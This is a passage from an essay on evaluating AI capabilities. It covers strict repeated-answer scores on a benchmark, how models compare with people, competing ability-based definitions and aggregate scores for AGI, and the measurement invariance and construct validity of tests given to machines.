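(number of ways to choose 4 answers from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

The testers multiply this share across the four questions. Suppose a model answers three of them correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. It has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. The share is 1 for each of the first three questions. For the fourth, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers from six include no wrong answer, so the strict score is 5/15, or 33%.

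| Model | Single tries | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The difference matters to anyone who wants to leave a model working unattended, because its later answers have to be as good as its first.

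Four people answered the original question in each group without tools, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better on single tries, so the results don't show that people are more reliable. The models did this even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had answered wrongly, and dropped those that fewer than three of the four people solved.

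Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. Estimating one from a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly wouldn't be fair. That would give a 21% chance of getting all 16 right if the questions were unrelated, but a person who sees the same question four times will mostly repeat the same answer.

People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of questions. On the full set of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and best on vision (84%). In the final set, models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. About 73% of the models' wrong answers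 came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

More reasoning barely improved the models' vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. ARC-AGI-3 can't reveal this weakness, since models receive its grids as text.

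### Adding up separate abilities

Uneven results like these raise the question of how to describe a system as a whole. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of studies of which human test scores rise and fall together. There are ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

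| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 57 in total, as would a system with 5.7 points in every ability, but that system would be mediocre at everything. GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing what it had just experienced, the ability that continual learning depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

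The total also depends on whether knowledge should count. Chollet argues that tests of flexibility should leave out crystallized abilities (accumulated knowledge and skills) and focus on abilities that help a system acquire new skills. When general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are excluded, GPT-5 scores 28 of the remaining 70 points, or 40%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten abilities but combines their scores differently. The ordinary average lets a high score offset a low one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this, and the harmonic mean allows even less. GPT-5 scores 58 with the ordinary average (Fourati's figures differ slightly from those above), 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results across the range of means from ordinary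 to harmonic, which gives 24.

The geometric mean brings out the missing ability, but it makes the result look more precise than it is. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny number. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39. Nobody can measure whether a model's long-term memory is at 1% or 0.0001%, so a reader learns more from the profile than from any of these totals.

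The scores are also old, as the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Current systems can save notes and condense long histories, but it isn't obvious how many points these abilities should earn. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a workaround that hides the lack of real long-term storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

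*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework, which lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into an overall score.

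Percentiles are easier to interpret than points, but they can set a harsher standard than they seem to. One of the milestones is beating the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but most people would still fail.

The framework has no results yet, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Several faculties lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Of these, learning and social cognition matter most in Oudeyer's account of the human niche.

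Another approach, ADeLe, which Hernández-Orallo helped develop, rates how much each question requires of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, instead of assigning the question to a single faculty. A system's level for an ability is roughly the level of question at which it succeeds half the time. If a system solves 90% of questions that need level 2 reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its reasoning level is 3, and a tester can predict that it will struggle with a new task that needs level 4. A zero for one ability would stay visible here too, provided that some questions require that ability, but short written questions can hardly require learning over weeks.

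### Do human tests work on machines?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new tests for it instead. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, because whatever number the monitor shows is not a pulse.

Psychologists try out a test on a sample of the population it is meant for, to check that the questions measure the intended trait. This doesn't show that the questions measure the same trait in a language model. For example, many personality tests include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score for the second. A model that answers 5 out of 5 to both gets a 5 and a 1, which average 3. Human averages are often close to 3 as well, so a model that strongly agrees with everything can appear to have a normal personality.

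The technical requirement is measurement invariance. In the simplest model, the answer to question i is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, such as talkativeness or reasoning ability, λᵢ is how strongly question i reflects it, αᵢ is the question's starting level, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant if people and models with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer. Without invariance, a person and a model can get the same score but have different levels of the trait.

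The results of Humanity's First Exam and the Vietnamese exams suggest that this requirement is often not met. If one ability explained everyone's scores in the same way, the same questions would be hard for people and models. But a model that can do long division may be unable to count mugs in a picture, a task that nearly anyone who can do long division can manage.

Another, more practical flaw in human tests is that a system may already contain the answers. Chollet points out that developers can see the questions in intelligence tests, work out the solutions themselves and write them into the program. Ying and colleagues add that language models were probably trained on the classic psychological tests along with the answers.

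The best argument for comparing machines with people is that human-like intelligence has no other reference point. Tests built only from patterns in machines' behaviour might measure something real and consistent that has nothing to do with coping in the human world. Testers also need people to check that the tasks are solvable. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the objection to this comparison by measuring what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses.

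These positions conflict less than they appear to. If an agent finishes a new game in 20 actions and the median successful person needs 40, the agent was more efficient at that game, and this comparison doesn't assume that the two share a trait. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative. They object to using the game result to draw conclusions about the agent's intelligence or how it would learn a job. Decades of research support some inferences of this kind for people, but researchers have to establish them again for machines. So people should determine which tasks matter and what counts as doing well, but interpreting a machine's score requires evidence from machines.

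### Establishing construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if it is private, fair and carefully scored.

Many researchers have used the Sally-Anne test to assess theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, in language models. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Psychologists designed the test to find out when children reach a particular stage, not to cover the whole ability. Ying and colleagues cite a review that found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind. A model might pass the Sally-Anne test by recognising the story or by being good with language, so a pass is weak evidence that it could tell when a colleague is only pretending to agree.

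They want designers to begin by stating what the tested ability includes and excludes, and what should happen if a tester changes the task. For a test of learning from experience, a designer might predict that scores will fall if the tester wipes the system's memory between levels, but stay the same if the tester changes the colours. If wiping the memory makes no difference, the test probably measures something else.

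The questions in a group should also measure the same ability. If they did, a model that lacked the ability would tend to fail the whole group. In Humanity's First Exam, the 12 best models' failures were spread across the groups almost as if they were independent. Most groups with a failure had failures on only one question, and different models often failed the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once and rarely failed the other questions. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the four questions required the same reasoning, but that variant was evidently harder for models. People answered only the original questions, so nobody knows whether they would also find the variant harder.

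Scores on a test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less with scores on tests of different abilities. Suppose ten systems are tested on how quickly they learn new games, how many corrections they need to learn an unfamiliar office procedure, and how well they do in a geography quiz. If the game scores correlate at 0.8 with fast learning in the office and 0.2 with geography, the game test probably measures learning. If both correlations are 0.8, it may only measure how good each system is overall. The second outcome is quite likely, because researchers using item response models have found that scores on very different AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

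The office procedure is the most important part of this check because it shows whether the score predicts anything outside the test. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how their ten faculties relate to performance in real tasks. Researchers also have yet to find this out for ARC-AGI-3. The models' failures on Epoch AI's own work don't show whether models that learn games faster also learn jobs faster.

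Testing whether game scores predict performance at work would require systems with a wide range of scores, all tested on the same jobs. The top models now all score between 98% and 100%, so a correlation among them would mostly reflect chance. Researchers could include older and weaker models, but those are worse at almost everything, so the game scores would seem to predict success at any job. A more convincing experiment would train copies of a single model to learn new games faster, while keeping their knowledge as similar as possible. If those copies also needed fewer corrections in office work, that would be much stronger evidence that the games measure an ability the work requires.
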